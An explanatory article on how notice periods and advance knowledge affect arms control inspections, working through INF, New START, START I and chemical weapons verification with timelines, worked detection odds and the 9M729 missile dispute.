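# Notice periods and advance knowledge of inspections in arms control

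## What notice and foreknowledge give an inspected party

Arms control inspections are visits by foreign or international officials to military bases, factories and laboratories to check that a state is keeping to a treaty. The inspectors usually have to announce that they are coming. The time between that formal announcement and their arrival is the notice period, which has ranged from zero to a week or more. Foreknowledge is broader and covers whatever the inspected party knows about an inspection's time, place or purpose before it begins, whether it learned this from the inspectors or from its own spies.

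A party that knows an inspection is coming can prepare for it. The same hours that let an honest base commander find the keys and lock away unrelated secrets also let a dishonest one burn files and drive missiles into the woods. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, faced this problem in two missile treaties, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and New START of 2010. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, faces it at hundreds of plants. So do the inspectors of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the global ban on poison gas that took effect in 1997. Inspectors faced the most hostile form of the problem in Iraq, where the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected the country's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 to 1998.

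### How arms control verification works

Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a guide for the US Congress, describes verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. It starts with each party declaring what it has and where, such as the number of missiles at a base or the amount of plutonium in a store. The supporting rules Woolf lists include a duty to keep all weapons limited by the agreement in named places. Where that duty applies, a single missile found anywhere else is a violation, and no one needs to count the rest to establish it.

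On-site inspections check what states have declared. In *On-Site Inspections* (1999), a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Rich Hooper, who managed the IAEA's reform programme, reports that the agency carried out 2,499 inspections at 670 facilities in 1997. He compares the work to a financial audit, which can show that the books are correct without showing that they are complete. A state that means to cheat will probably do it at a site it never declared. Some agreements therefore allow inspections of undeclared sites too. Under the CWC, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, declared or not.

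Satellites, radar and electronic listening posts can monitor a site from outside without the host country's permission. Woolf writes that the United States and Russia get most of their verification information this way. Analysts can spot a new building or a convoy leaving a gate, but they cannot see into a locked room, so remote monitoring works best alongside on-site inspection. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) rehearsed an inspection to confirm that a storage site held no nuclear weapons, and combined the visit with satellite images of the site.

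Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wrote in the 1999 UNIDIR collection that inspectors can confirm only that nothing irregular appears to be going on at one location at one point in time. Notice matters because it gives the inspected party a chance to arrange what inspectors will see at that time.

### What a state can know in advance, and how it gains time

An inspected party can know beforehand that an inspection is coming, when and where it will happen, and what the inspectors will examine. Each of these four facts helps a cheating party in a different way, and inspectors can withhold one while revealing another.

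A state that joins a treaty with inspections knows that inspectors will come, so it has plenty of time to choose its hiding places. The US Senate Intelligence Committee noted in its 1994 review of the Chemical Weapons Convention that Iraq had been "constantly on notice" of the need to hide its activities, whatever inspectors did to keep any single visit secret.

Knowing the date of an inspection lets a party halt illicit work for the day and start again afterwards. To prevent this, the IAEA picks the dates of some inspections at random.

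Knowing which site will be inspected matters most when a state has existing evidence to remove. A treaty can let inspectors announce an inspection long before site designation, when they name the place they will inspect. INF inspectors named the missile site only after they reached the point of entry, the agreed airport or city where an inspection team must enter the country. *INF Short-Notice Inspections* reports that the host then had nine hours to get them to the site. A state that knows when inspectors will come but not where must clean every site that holds evidence at once or guess which one they will choose. Game theorists have studied this contest formally.

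Treaties list the equipment inspectors may use, so what they will examine is often public. *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment* describes how INF inspectors could look around a prescribed area and take a few simple measurements, such as length, diameter and weight. A host could work out in advance what those measurements would miss. This foreknowledge is more dangerous in chemical inspections. The Senate Intelligence Committee cited a study by Kathleen Bailey, a former US arms control official, and colleagues, in which chemists fool the inspectors' instruments by diluting a telltale compound, masking it with another, or converting it into something less suspicious during a wash. These methods often depend on knowing which analysis the inspectors will run.

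An inspected party can gain time through formal notice, delay after the inspectors arrive, and secret intelligence. Leslie-Anne Levy of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, reported in the UNIDIR collection that formal notice for routine chemical inspections runs from 36 to 120 hours, depending on the type of facility and whether inspectors have been there before.

The rules also allow some delay. Once a team for a routine chemical inspection lands, the host has up to twelve hours to bring it to the site, and staff there may spend up to three more on a briefing. Fifteen hours can therefore lawfully pass between landing and the start of the inspection. A host acting in bad faith can delay longer. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996), Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, describes Iraqi escorts who blamed delays on bad weather and transport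 bottlenecks.

Secret intelligence is the hardest of the three to measure. A state can learn the name of the site from a spy or a bugged hotel room days before the official announcement, and the inspectors may never find out.

### Total warning against clean-up time

These gains add up. Call total warning the time from the moment the inspected party first learns the site, by whatever route, to the moment inspectors see it:

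total warning = intelligence lead + time from site designation to arrival + delay after arrival

The intelligence lead is how long before site designation the inspected party learned which site would be chosen. It is zero if the choice stayed secret. Formal notice that does not name a site adds nothing to the party's warning time for any particular site, though it lets the party put its clean-up crews on standby.

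Clean-up time is how long the inspected party needs to remove, destroy or disguise what inspectors would look for. A violation escapes detection if and only if the total warning time exceeds the clean-up time and no trace survives.

A hypothetical country hides three things on one army base: a box of production records for a banned weapon, an undeclared missile launcher on a truck, and a laboratory with nerve agent residue in its floor and drains. Burning the records takes an hour. Finding a crew and driving the launcher to a distant barn takes twelve hours. Stripping the laboratory, scrubbing it and laying a new floor takes three weeks. Inspectors land, name the base and reach its gate nine hours later. The table shows what they find in three cases: the guards admit them immediately, the guards argue for six hours first, or the guards argue for six hours and a spy had also told the country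 which base would be inspected thirty days before the inspectors named it.

| Object | Clean-up time | 9 hours' warning | 15 hours' warning | 30 days and 15 hours' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1 hour | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Launcher | 12 hours | Found | Gone | Gone |
| Laboratory | 3 weeks | Found | Found | Clean, unless traces survive |

An argument at the gate gives the host time to save the launcher but makes no difference to anything else. Even then, the host can move the launcher out only if the inspectors aren't watching every exit while they wait. UNSCOM used hovering helicopters to watch the exits. The host can still use the delay to destroy things indoors.

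An inspected party can destroy records within any ordinary notice period. To find them intact, inspectors would need an unannounced inspection, one with no formal notice, and would have to reach the records before anyone destroyed them. A regime that limits large objects, such as missile launchers, can give more warning. It can also impose movement restrictions, which require the party to keep treaty-limited items at a site from the time it is designated for inspection until the inspectors arrive. These restrictions cannot physically hold a launcher in place, but they make driving it to a hiding place a separate violation, and a satellite may photograph it on the open road.

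If the warning is long enough, detecting what happened at the laboratory depends entirely on the traces left behind. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) uses the term "persistence times" for the times over which evidence of an event is detectable. The chance of detection is the chance that inspectors do something capable of revealing the event while the evidence lasts, multiplied by the chance that their method recognises the evidence when they meet it. If evidence is detectable for 73 days of the year and one inspection falls on a random day, the inspection has a 73 in 365 chance, or one in five, of coming at the right time. If the method works half the time, the overall chance of detection is one in ten.

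A party that knows about an inspection in advance can end those 73 days early, before the visit, if the evidence can be removed. Paper can be, but radioactive contamination is much harder to get rid of. Inspectors have found traces of nuclear material even after the host demolished the building.

Clean-up time is also less fixed than the example suggests, and a crew with three weeks does a better job than one with three days. Tucker concluded from Iraq that a short interval makes a violator rush, which raises the odds of leaving something behind. Hiding evidence can also hamper the weapons programme, since it loses any records it burns, and a launcher hidden in a barn is some way from its crew and base. Tucker considered the added expense and political risk a deterrent even if inspectors catch nobody.

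How much inspectors can still learn from a cleaned site is disputed. US intelligence agencies told the Senate in the 1990s that a determined state could thwart challenge inspections of undeclared sites by using the delays that the CWC permits together with managed access, the rules that let an inspected party shield secrets unrelated to the treaty while still showing that it complies. The Senate Intelligence Committee also cited Karen Jansen, a US Army chemical officer who had led an UNSCOM team. Jansen wrote that Iraq had months to clean up the obvious sites, but that trained inspectors could still tell at which ones it had something to hide. The agencies were more pessimistic about the same inspections. They judged that UNSCOM, even with far greater powers than the CWC grants, was unlikely ever to produce an accurate count of Iraq's chemical weapons.

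Both views can be right, because Jansen was writing about raising suspicion and the agencies about establishing a full account. Jansen also conceded that UNSCOM's freedom to arrive without notice had helped. Inspectors may leave a scrubbed building sure that something happened there but unable to say what or how much. Warning therefore helps a cheat most when other governments insist on proof before they act. The Committee saw this and urged the United States to press its questions without waiting for incontrovertible evidence.

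### Why states insist on notice

Honest states also want notice, mostly for good reasons. The most obvious is safety. Chemical plants and munitions stores are dangerous for visitors who don't know them, and the briefing that delays a chemical inspection team covers the site's safety rules. In Iraq, UN helicopters could not fly safely until air defence crews had stood down, but warning them also gave Iraqi officials clues about the target.

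The host also has to supply escorts, lodging, meals and transport for the team, which is a large job. According to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, the US directorate that both conducts inspections and escorts foreign inspectors had more than 600 employees by the mid-2000s. Travel can delay an inspection even when everyone acts in good faith. Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), the record of an expert workshop, includes a fictional scenario in which 30 inspectors have to reach a remote country. Two airlines fly there daily, each with ten free seats, and no charter or military aircraft is available. The team therefore needs two days to arrive, and the arrival of the first 20 inspectors gives the host a day's warning of the other ten.

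Protecting secrets is the most contested reason for giving notice. The British government ran trial challenge inspections at its own facilities and concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow any access, as John Walker of the Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop. But access had to be limited, which made careful site preparation essential. Staff have to cover equipment, put documents away and log off computers. Companies have similar worries about their chemical processes. These preparations take hours, and from a distance it is hard to tell whether a crew is covering a secret radar or an illegal reactor.

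The United States wanted both to catch other countries' violations and to protect its own defence plants and chemical firms. The executive branch told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the CWC's rules for challenge inspections largely followed the American proposal, and the Committee concluded that a host's power to frustrate inspectors came largely from the conflict between these aims. Domestic law also takes time, because officials must notify a private American site facing a challenge inspection and ask whether it consents, under the procedure in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*.

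Sovereignty underlies the practical reasons for wanting notice. For decades Soviet leaders refused to let inspectors near their most important weapons because they saw inspection as a cover for spying. When the American envoy Averell Harriman argued for inspections to verify a ban on nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev compared him to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone, according to the Arms Control Association. Iraq accepted inspections without notice in May 1991, but it had just lost a war, and the Security Council was implicitly threatening more force. States that were free to refuse have usually insisted on at least some warning.

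## INF Treaty inspections: the site named only on arrival

The United States and the Soviet Union, either of which could have refused inspections, accepted a compromise in the INF Treaty of December 1987. The host country was told early that inspectors were coming, but only later which site they would visit. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave both countries three years to destroy their existing ones. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

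INF inspectors did not need surprise when they came to watch a country destroy missiles. The country announced the date and place itself, and the inspectors gave 72 hours' notice and named the site at the same time. In short-notice inspections, they checked the number of missiles and launchers at a base against the host's declaration, or checked that a closed base had stayed closed. The host might have something to hide there, so the inspectors did not name the site until after they had landed.

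### One inspection, hour by hour

The U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty* reproduces the full agreement, including the Inspection Protocol, which sets the timetable. The inspecting side had to give at least 16 hours' notice before landing. It then chose when to name the site, between four and 24 hours after the planned arrival time. The table assumes that the inspecting side gave the minimum notice and the host took all the time the rules allowed.

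| Step | Hours after notice, shortest wait | Hours after notice, longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors land at the point of entry | 16 | 16 |
| Inspectors name the site | 20 | 40 |
| Movement restrictions take effect | 21 | 41 |
| Inspectors reach the site | 29 | 49 |
| Briefing ends and inspection begins | 30 | 50 |
| Inspection ends | 54 | 74 |

Suppose an American team wanted to inspect Postavy, a base in what is now Belarus. The treaty lists nine SS-20s there, mobile missiles that each carried three warheads and could reach Western Europe. The two governments had already approved each other's lists of inspectors and issued them visas valid for at least two years, so a visa request could not alert the host or delay the team.

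The notice period began when Washington sent a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a permanent communications link between the two governments. The message gave the airport, the arrival time, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and the time when the team leader would name the site. Moscow had an hour to acknowledge it. When the team landed, Soviet escorts met the aircraft and examined the inspectors' equipment. At the appointed time, the team leader named the site, Postavy, and gave its coordinates.

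The Soviet side then had one hour to impose movement restrictions. From that point until the inspectors arrived, no missile, missile stage, launcher or support equipment covered by the treaty could leave the base. The nine hours for transport also ran from the appointed time. If the host missed that deadline, the inspectors could go ahead late or cancel the visit without it counting against their annual quota. Either way, a host that caused the delay would still have gained extra hours of warning.

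At the base, an escort gave the team leader a count of the treaty-limited items and a diagram showing where each one was. The briefing and safety procedures could take no more than an hour. The team had at most ten inspectors, who could split into pairs, patrol the perimeter and watch the exits. No vehicle big enough to carry a treaty-limited item could leave until the inspectors had checked it.

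Inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold an item limited by the treaty. At Soviet sites, the smallest such items included the first stage of an SS-12 missile, which was 4.38 metres long. Inspectors were not looking for documents, which the host could have burned long before they arrived.

The inspection could last 24 hours, or up to eight hours longer if the escort agreed. The team then had to return to Moscow and leave the country within a day, without going on to a second base. The protocol also allowed only one short-notice inspection of an active site at a time, so once the team leader had named Postavy, the commanders of all other active missile bases knew that theirs would not be inspected until another notice arrived.

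### Twenty visits a year to about 130 sites

Because inspectors named the site only after they arrived, a few inspectors could put many sites at risk of inspection. In *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the US agency that carried out the inspections, Harahan counts 130 Soviet and 31 American sites open to inspection when the treaty took effect. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

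If the Soviet Union had hidden an extra missile at one of its 130 sites, American inspectors visiting 20 different sites chosen at random in a year would have had a 20 in 130 chance, or about 15 percent, of visiting the right one. With missiles hidden at five sites, the chance of visiting at least one would have been about 57 percent. The true chances would have been slightly higher because a few of the 130 sites were not open to short-notice visits.

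These odds would have meant little if the first message had named the site, because the host would have had about 30 hours to clear that one place and could have left the other four alone. Since the site was secret, the host had to clear all five whenever a message arrived, up to 20 times a year, or risk the inspectors choosing one it had not cleared.

The host had time to drive a hidden launcher away from any base, because movement restrictions began only after the inspectors named the site, at least 20 hours after the first message. But repeating the trip up to 20 times a year would have given satellites many chances to photograph the launcher. The inspections could therefore make cheating at known bases risky and awkward, but they could do little about cheating elsewhere.

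The first message also narrowed down the possible sites, because inspectors had to use the point of entry closest to the site. A message naming Moscow meant that the site was in the western Soviet Union, where *INF Short-Notice Inspections* counts 72 missile bases and support facilities. American bases in Europe were even easier to identify. The treaty lists only one American missile base in Italy, at Comiso in Sicily, so a Soviet message naming Rome all but identified the site at least 20 hours before the official announcement.

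Surprise also burdened the host. Neither country could meet the nine-hour deadline without aircraft on call, and the US Air Force agreed to give INF flights priority and to provide backup planes in case of breakdowns. Soviet inspectors landing at Dulles airport near Washington could choose among five sites in the eastern half of the country. Harahan notes that only the Maryland site was within easy reach. The others were in Alabama, Florida, Oklahoma and Texas, and American escorts had to be ready to take the team to any of them.

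In the first three years, each side used its full quota of 60 short-notice visits, and no inspection lasted more than 24 hours. At the end of 1988, after about 150 American inspections of all kinds, a Latvian journalist asked Roland Lajoie, the US agency's director, whether he had any complaints. Lajoie replied that the Soviet side was fulfilling the treaty "irreproachably".

A clean record could mean that surprise inspections deterred cheating or that neither side meant to cheat. The second explanation is at least plausible, because the Soviet Union had agreed to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and was destroying them in front of American witnesses. The INF record is therefore better evidence that two rival powers could tolerate late site designation than that it deterred either of them from cheating.

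The count also became simpler with time. Until the last missiles were gone, an SS-20 could lawfully be away from its base, either elsewhere in the surrounding deployment area or in transit to another site. The owner had up to 48 hours after a transit ended to report it. If an inspector found eight missiles where the declaration listed nine, the ninth might be lawfully elsewhere, or its absence might be a violation. After May 1991 neither side could have any missiles of these types, apart from a few disabled ones on display, so a single working SS-20 anywhere would have proved a violation.

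### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to hold the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty did not cover because its range was about 10,500 kilometres. The SS-25 was also mobile and travelled in a sealed canister on its launcher. American negotiators worried that an SS-20 could be inside an SS-25 canister. Inspectors could visit the converted bases because they had once held INF missiles, but the treaty let them examine an SS-25 canister only from the outside.

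The negotiators' solution relied on the warheads. An SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. In the summer of 1989 a special American team took neutron detectors to two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s, and recorded what each kind of canister emitted. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on the spot, and these became the benchmarks for later inspections.

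An agreement of December 1989 set out how to check missiles in canisters at converted bases. Inspectors measured the neutrons coming from each canister and compared the result with the benchmark. If the two differed by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister and show what was inside. Otherwise, both sides accepted that the missile was outside the treaty.

Neutron readings count warheads, so a host could in principle have evaded detection by loading an SS-20 with one warhead instead of three. The agreement also let inspectors pick one canister at random after the measurements, whatever the results, and have the host open it, which would have exposed the deception.

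If a base had nine canisters and one hid an SS-20, inspectors who opened one at random would have a one in nine chance of finding it. If three hid SS-20s, the chance of finding one would be one in three. These chances are modest for a single visit, but the host could do nothing to lower them. It had nine hours to prepare after learning which base the inspectors had chosen, but no time after learning which canister they would open. New START inspectors later used the same method, choosing an individual missile after they arrived at a base.

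Inspectors saw inside one randomly chosen canister rather than nine, so the Soviet Union also revealed little of a missile it was entitled to keep secret. Because the inspectors could have opened any canister, they still gained much of the assurance that opening all of them would have given.

### What the inspectors could not visit

The treaty gave inspectors no right to visit unlisted sites. A country that suspected a warehouse of secretly storing missiles could only study it by satellite and complain. The CWC later allowed challenge inspections of undeclared sites. The INF Treaty also barred short-notice inspections of launch sites for research rockets and of factories that had made the banned missiles.

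The treaty partly filled the factory gap by stationing inspectors permanently at one plant in each country. Up to 30 Americans watched the gate at Votkinsk, which had assembled SS-20s, while a Soviet team did the same at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams worked around the clock all year. The Americans could measure any vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20, take X-ray images of canisters leaving the plant, and look inside eight canisters a year. A permanent team needs no notice period because it is always at the site. But the American team could check only what came out of Votkinsk.

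Bases that held SS-25s but had never held INF missiles were also closed to inspectors, but the negotiators arranged for the missiles there to be displayed to satellites at short notice. For up to three years, the United States could ask six times a year for a display at one such base. Within six hours of a request, the Soviet Union had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and bring the missiles and their launchers into the open. These had to stay in the open until twelve hours after the request, which gave satellites time to photograph them.

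The treaty's ban had no end date, but all on-site inspections ended in May 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. From then on, each side had to rely on its own intelligence to tell whether the other was complying.

### The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile

Russia was interested in leaving the treaty by 2005, when its defence minister raised the possibility with his American counterpart, according to a post in *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection by specialists on Arms Control Wonk. US intelligence later concluded that Russia had secretly begun work on a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Flight tests began in 2008 at Kapustin Yar, a test site in western Russia, seven years after the inspectors had left.

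Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed testing missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Russia first fired the 9M729 "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range army missile. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

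American officials began telling members of Congress about their concerns in late 2011 and raised them with Russia in May 2013. In July 2014, the State Department formally accused Russia of violating the treaty. It withheld most of the evidence from the public but later said it had given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of companies that built the missile and launcher. Press reports said Russia had deployed the missile by the end of 2016, with one unit at Kapustin Yar and another at a base elsewhere in the country.

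Russia at first denied that the 9M729 missile existed. After the United States named the missile publicly in late 2017, Russia acknowledged it but said that it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at its maximum range. In January 2019, Russia invited foreign military attachés and journalists to see a canister for the missile. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away. Russia had chosen the date, the place and the canister, so the display lacked the features that made the random opening of an SS-25 canister informative. The United States left the treaty on August 2, 2019.

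If inspections had continued past 2001, they might have caught the 9M729. Inspectors would have had one advantage, a claim to visit at least part of Kapustin Yar, because the Soviet Union had destroyed SS-20s there and the treaty listed an elimination facility at the site. They might have seen an unfamiliar launcher and asked about it.

Inspectors would still have had poor odds of detecting the missile. At the final rate of ten visits a year for all listed sites, Russia could have tested between visits. After receiving notice of an inspection, it would have had at least 20 hours to postpone a launch and move the launcher before inspectors named Kapustin Yar as the site. Inspectors would also have had to stay within the boundaries drawn in the 1980s. Any new factory or base built for the missile would have been off the list, though a right to inspect undeclared sites might have solved that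 problem.

An inspection would not have shown how far the missile could fly. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel, and Russia said that the 9M729 was longer than a permitted missile only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. Inspectors could have confirmed the length but not the explanation. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2019 Andrea Thompson, the US official responsible for arms control, rejected a Russian offer to show the missile, saying that inspecting it would not confirm its range. Even an inspector who arrived without warning and found a 9M729 on its launcher would have needed flight data from American intelligence to prove that Russia had broken the treaty.

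## New START inspections and their suspension

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, limited long-range nuclear weapons without banning them. A Russian missile with four warheads was allowed as long as Russia had declared four and its total was within the limit, whereas any working SS-20 found after May 1991 violated the INF Treaty. New START inspectors therefore had to count warheads, which are hidden under a missile's nose cone.

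The treaty took effect in February 2011 and gave each country seven years to meet three limits. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's explanation of the text for the Senate, each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A missile counted as deployed if it was in its launcher (a silo, vehicle or submarine tube). Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so a count of the weapons actually on board would have been zero.

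Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at missile, submarine and bomber bases with deployed weapons. The other eight, called Type Two, mostly covered non-deployed weapons at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. Inspectors also used Type Two visits to confirm that the host had destroyed or converted launchers and was not misusing closed sites. Woolf reports that the United States made 16 inspections and Russia made 17 in the treaty's first 11 months.

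### From the first message to the base

New START kept the INF practice of naming the site only after the inspectors landed, but it gave the host more time at almost every step. The inspecting side had to send its first message during working hours and at least 32 hours before landing, twice the INF minimum. The team leader had to name the site and the type of inspection within four hours of landing. The host then had an hour to impose movement restrictions and 24 hours to bring the team to the site. The table assumes the minimum notice and the latest time allowed for every later step.

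| Step | Hours after the first message |
|---|---|
| Inspectors land at the point of entry | 32 |
| Team leader names the site | 36 |
| Movement restrictions take effect | 37 |
| Inspectors reach the site | 60 |
| Briefing ends and the leader picks a missile | 61 |

Under the INF Treaty, hosts had nine hours to transport the inspection team to the site. According to the US analysis, New START's negotiators chose 24 hours so that inspectors could travel safely and fewer teams would miss the deadline because of bad weather. The change gave a dishonest host up to 15 more hours between learning which site would be inspected and the inspectors' arrival.

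To offset this, New START restricted much more than movement. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* barred the base from sending away missiles, mobile launchers or any closed vehicle big enough to hide one. It also barred the crew from opening closed silo doors, taking missiles out of their launchers, or starting work to add or remove warheads. Submarines had to stay in the waters around the base and out of dry dock. The only general exception was for emergencies involving a weapon or its launcher. Read literally, the ban on starting warhead work did not require a crew to stop work already under way.

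The host could also have sent many of its weapons away before the restrictions began. If fewer than half of a base's deployed land-based missiles were present, the team leader could name another site served by the same point of entry, or go home without using up an inspection. The threshold was 70 percent for bombers and only 30 percent for submarine missiles, because submarines spend much of their time at sea.

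Under the INF Treaty, once a team named one base, commanders at every other active base knew they would not be inspected until the next notice. New START removed this assurance by letting a team go straight from one site to another, if its leader had announced a second inspection when naming the first site. The leader could wait until the paperwork for the first inspection was nearly finished before naming the second site, and the host then had 24 hours to get the team there.

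### Counting the warheads on one missile

When inspectors reached a missile base, an escort gave their team leader a written list showing how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The leader picked one missile to check only after the briefing. The host had therefore committed to a warhead count for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would check.

At a silo base, the inspectors drove to the chosen silo and used a satellite receiver to confirm it was the right one. They watched from no more than 50 metres away while the host opened the silo. The crew could then remove the missile's front section, which holds the warheads, and drive it elsewhere for viewing while the inspectors followed.

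The crew could prepare the front section out of the inspectors' sight to protect the design of the warheads. It could also cover each warhead, provided the covers did not interfere with the count. To stop the crew from secretly removing an extra warhead during this stage, inspectors searched the room beforehand and then watched or sealed every exit. Each inspector could view the covered warheads for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away.

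A missile can also carry decoys and ballast, which did not count towards the limit. A host might have passed off a warhead as one of these, so inspectors could demand proof that an object was not nuclear. The host could provide it with a neutron detector. An escort first took two readings of background radiation and averaged them. The threshold was that average plus four times its square root:

threshold = background + 4 × √background

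With an average background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. If the object's reading was 140 or less, both sides accepted that it was not nuclear. Random counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, so a non-nuclear object would rarely exceed 140 by chance.

### The odds of picking the right missile

A hypothetical base has 50 silo missiles, each declared to carry one warhead, but three of them secretly carry three each. An inspector who picks one missile at random has a 6 percent chance of exposing the violation.

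Repeated visits improve the odds of detection. Each random check has a 94 percent chance of missing the three overloaded missiles. If the host leaves the extra warheads in place, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in *n* visits is 1 − 0.94ⁿ.

| Visits to the base | Chance of finding an overloaded missile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 20 | 71% |

An inspecting side could make at most two Type One visits a year to the same base, so 20 visits would take at least ten years. But the violation is small, since two extra warheads on each of three missiles add only six warheads, or 0.4 percent of the 1,550 limit.

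A larger violation is easier to find. Suppose the country has eight such bases and overloads three missiles at each, which adds 48 warheads. If the inspecting side uses all ten Type One inspections at these bases, it has a 46 percent chance of finding an overloaded missile within a year. If the country overloads half of its 400 missiles instead, it gains 400 warheads, but the chance that all ten inspections miss the violation is about one in a thousand.

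According to Woolf, the United States has judged whether it can verify a treaty by whether it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. New START's single random check fits this standard because it was unlikely to find a few extra warheads but very likely to find a few hundred, provided that the host could not remove them first.

### What the base could change in time

Suppose a crew needs eight hours to remove the extra warheads from one silo missile. The first message gives the base at least 32 hours before the inspectors land, so one crew could unload the extra warheads from all three missiles in 24 hours.

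As under the INF Treaty, however, the host does not yet know which base the inspectors will choose, so it has to clear every cheating base served by that point of entry and put the warheads back afterwards. It also does not know the type of inspection, so it must do this up to 18 times a year, even though eight of the teams may be going to a storage depot or a repair plant.

Once the leader names the base, the crew has at most an hour before the restrictions take effect, too little time for an eight-hour job. To use the remaining 23 hours before the inspectors arrive, the host would have to break another rule by opening a silo, and a satellite may photograph the open silo.

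Another gap was that silos can be far from the building where inspectors are briefed, so the host might know for hours which missile they had picked before they could see it. INF inspectors who picked an SS-25 canister did not have to travel to it. The restrictions stayed in force for the chosen missile until the team reached it, but lapsed immediately for all the others. A crew with an eight-hour job would probably still run out of time, but a faster crew might not.

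Cheating was easier with mobile missiles, because driving a launcher away is much less work than unloading a silo. A base with 30 mobile launchers, three of them overloaded, could send those three into the forest as soon as the first message arrived. The 27 still at the base would be far above the 50 percent threshold, and inspectors could not pick the three that had left.

New START therefore relied on surprise about which base and which missile would be inspected. The 32-hour notice gave a host ample time to fix problems at any one base, but by the time the host learned which base inspectors had chosen, it could no longer lawfully fix them. It learned which missile they had chosen even later.

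### What START I had allowed

New START replaced the 1991 START I treaty, which had given inspectors more forms of access and expired in December 2009. START I's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required only 16 hours' notice for most short-notice visits. The team named the site between four and 24 hours after landing, or up to 48 hours for some types of visit. A START I host could therefore learn which site would be inspected as little as 20 hours after the first notice, compared with at least 32 hours under New START.

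START I had about a dozen types of inspection and exhibition, while New START had two types of inspection plus exhibitions. Some of the difference came from combining inspections, since a Type One inspection counted both missiles and warheads, which START I inspectors had counted on separate visits. But New START also dropped some inspection rights altogether.

START I allowed suspect-site inspections, which let a team check that a plant was not secretly assembling missiles for mobile launchers. It also let inspectors come and count mobile launchers after an exercise in which the launchers had dispersed from their bases. The inspectors had to name the base within 48 hours of the notice that the exercise was over, or within four hours of their planned landing, whichever came first.

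The INF Treaty introduced permanent monitoring at missile factories and START I continued it, but New START ended it. Instead, Russia had to announce each new missile 48 hours before it left the factory, and every missile had a unique identification number. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, argued that these rules would help the United States track individual missiles and see how quickly Russia was making them. An inspector who read a number at a depot could compare it with the record of that missile's movements.

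The identification numbers helped inspectors detect a missile that Russia had declared and then put in the wrong place, but they were less useful for finding one it had never declared. Monitors at the factory gate could have seen an undeclared missile leave. Without them, the United States depended on satellites, informants or a chance discovery during an inspection.

The treaty also made warhead inspections more important. START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads, even if it carried fewer. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. This was more accurate, but two identical missiles could now lawfully carry different numbers of warheads, and satellite images could not show how many each carried.

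The American and Russian presidents agreed in 2009 that the new rules should be "adapted, simplified, and made less costly", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). The report adds that both countries also wanted inspections to interfere less with military operations, and that after the Cold War each may have had more confidence that the other meant to comply. Some critics in the United States doubted that the rules would detect a violation, while others thought they would reveal too much to Russia. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

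### How the inspections stopped

The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. By the State Department's count, they had carried out 328 by then, close to the maximum the treaty allowed. They extended the treaty by five years in February 2021, but inspections did not resume.

By the time the United States pressed to resume inspections in 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Western governments had imposed sanctions and closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. On August 8, 2022, Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. It said the restrictions on flights and visas would keep its inspectors out of the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia. The US government replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming.

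The treaty allowed temporary exemptions from inspection in exceptional circumstances, and Russia used this clause to close every site at once. But the 2010 US analysis records an understanding that exemptions would be infrequent, and gives the examples of an air base supporting a military operation and a site damaged by a natural disaster.

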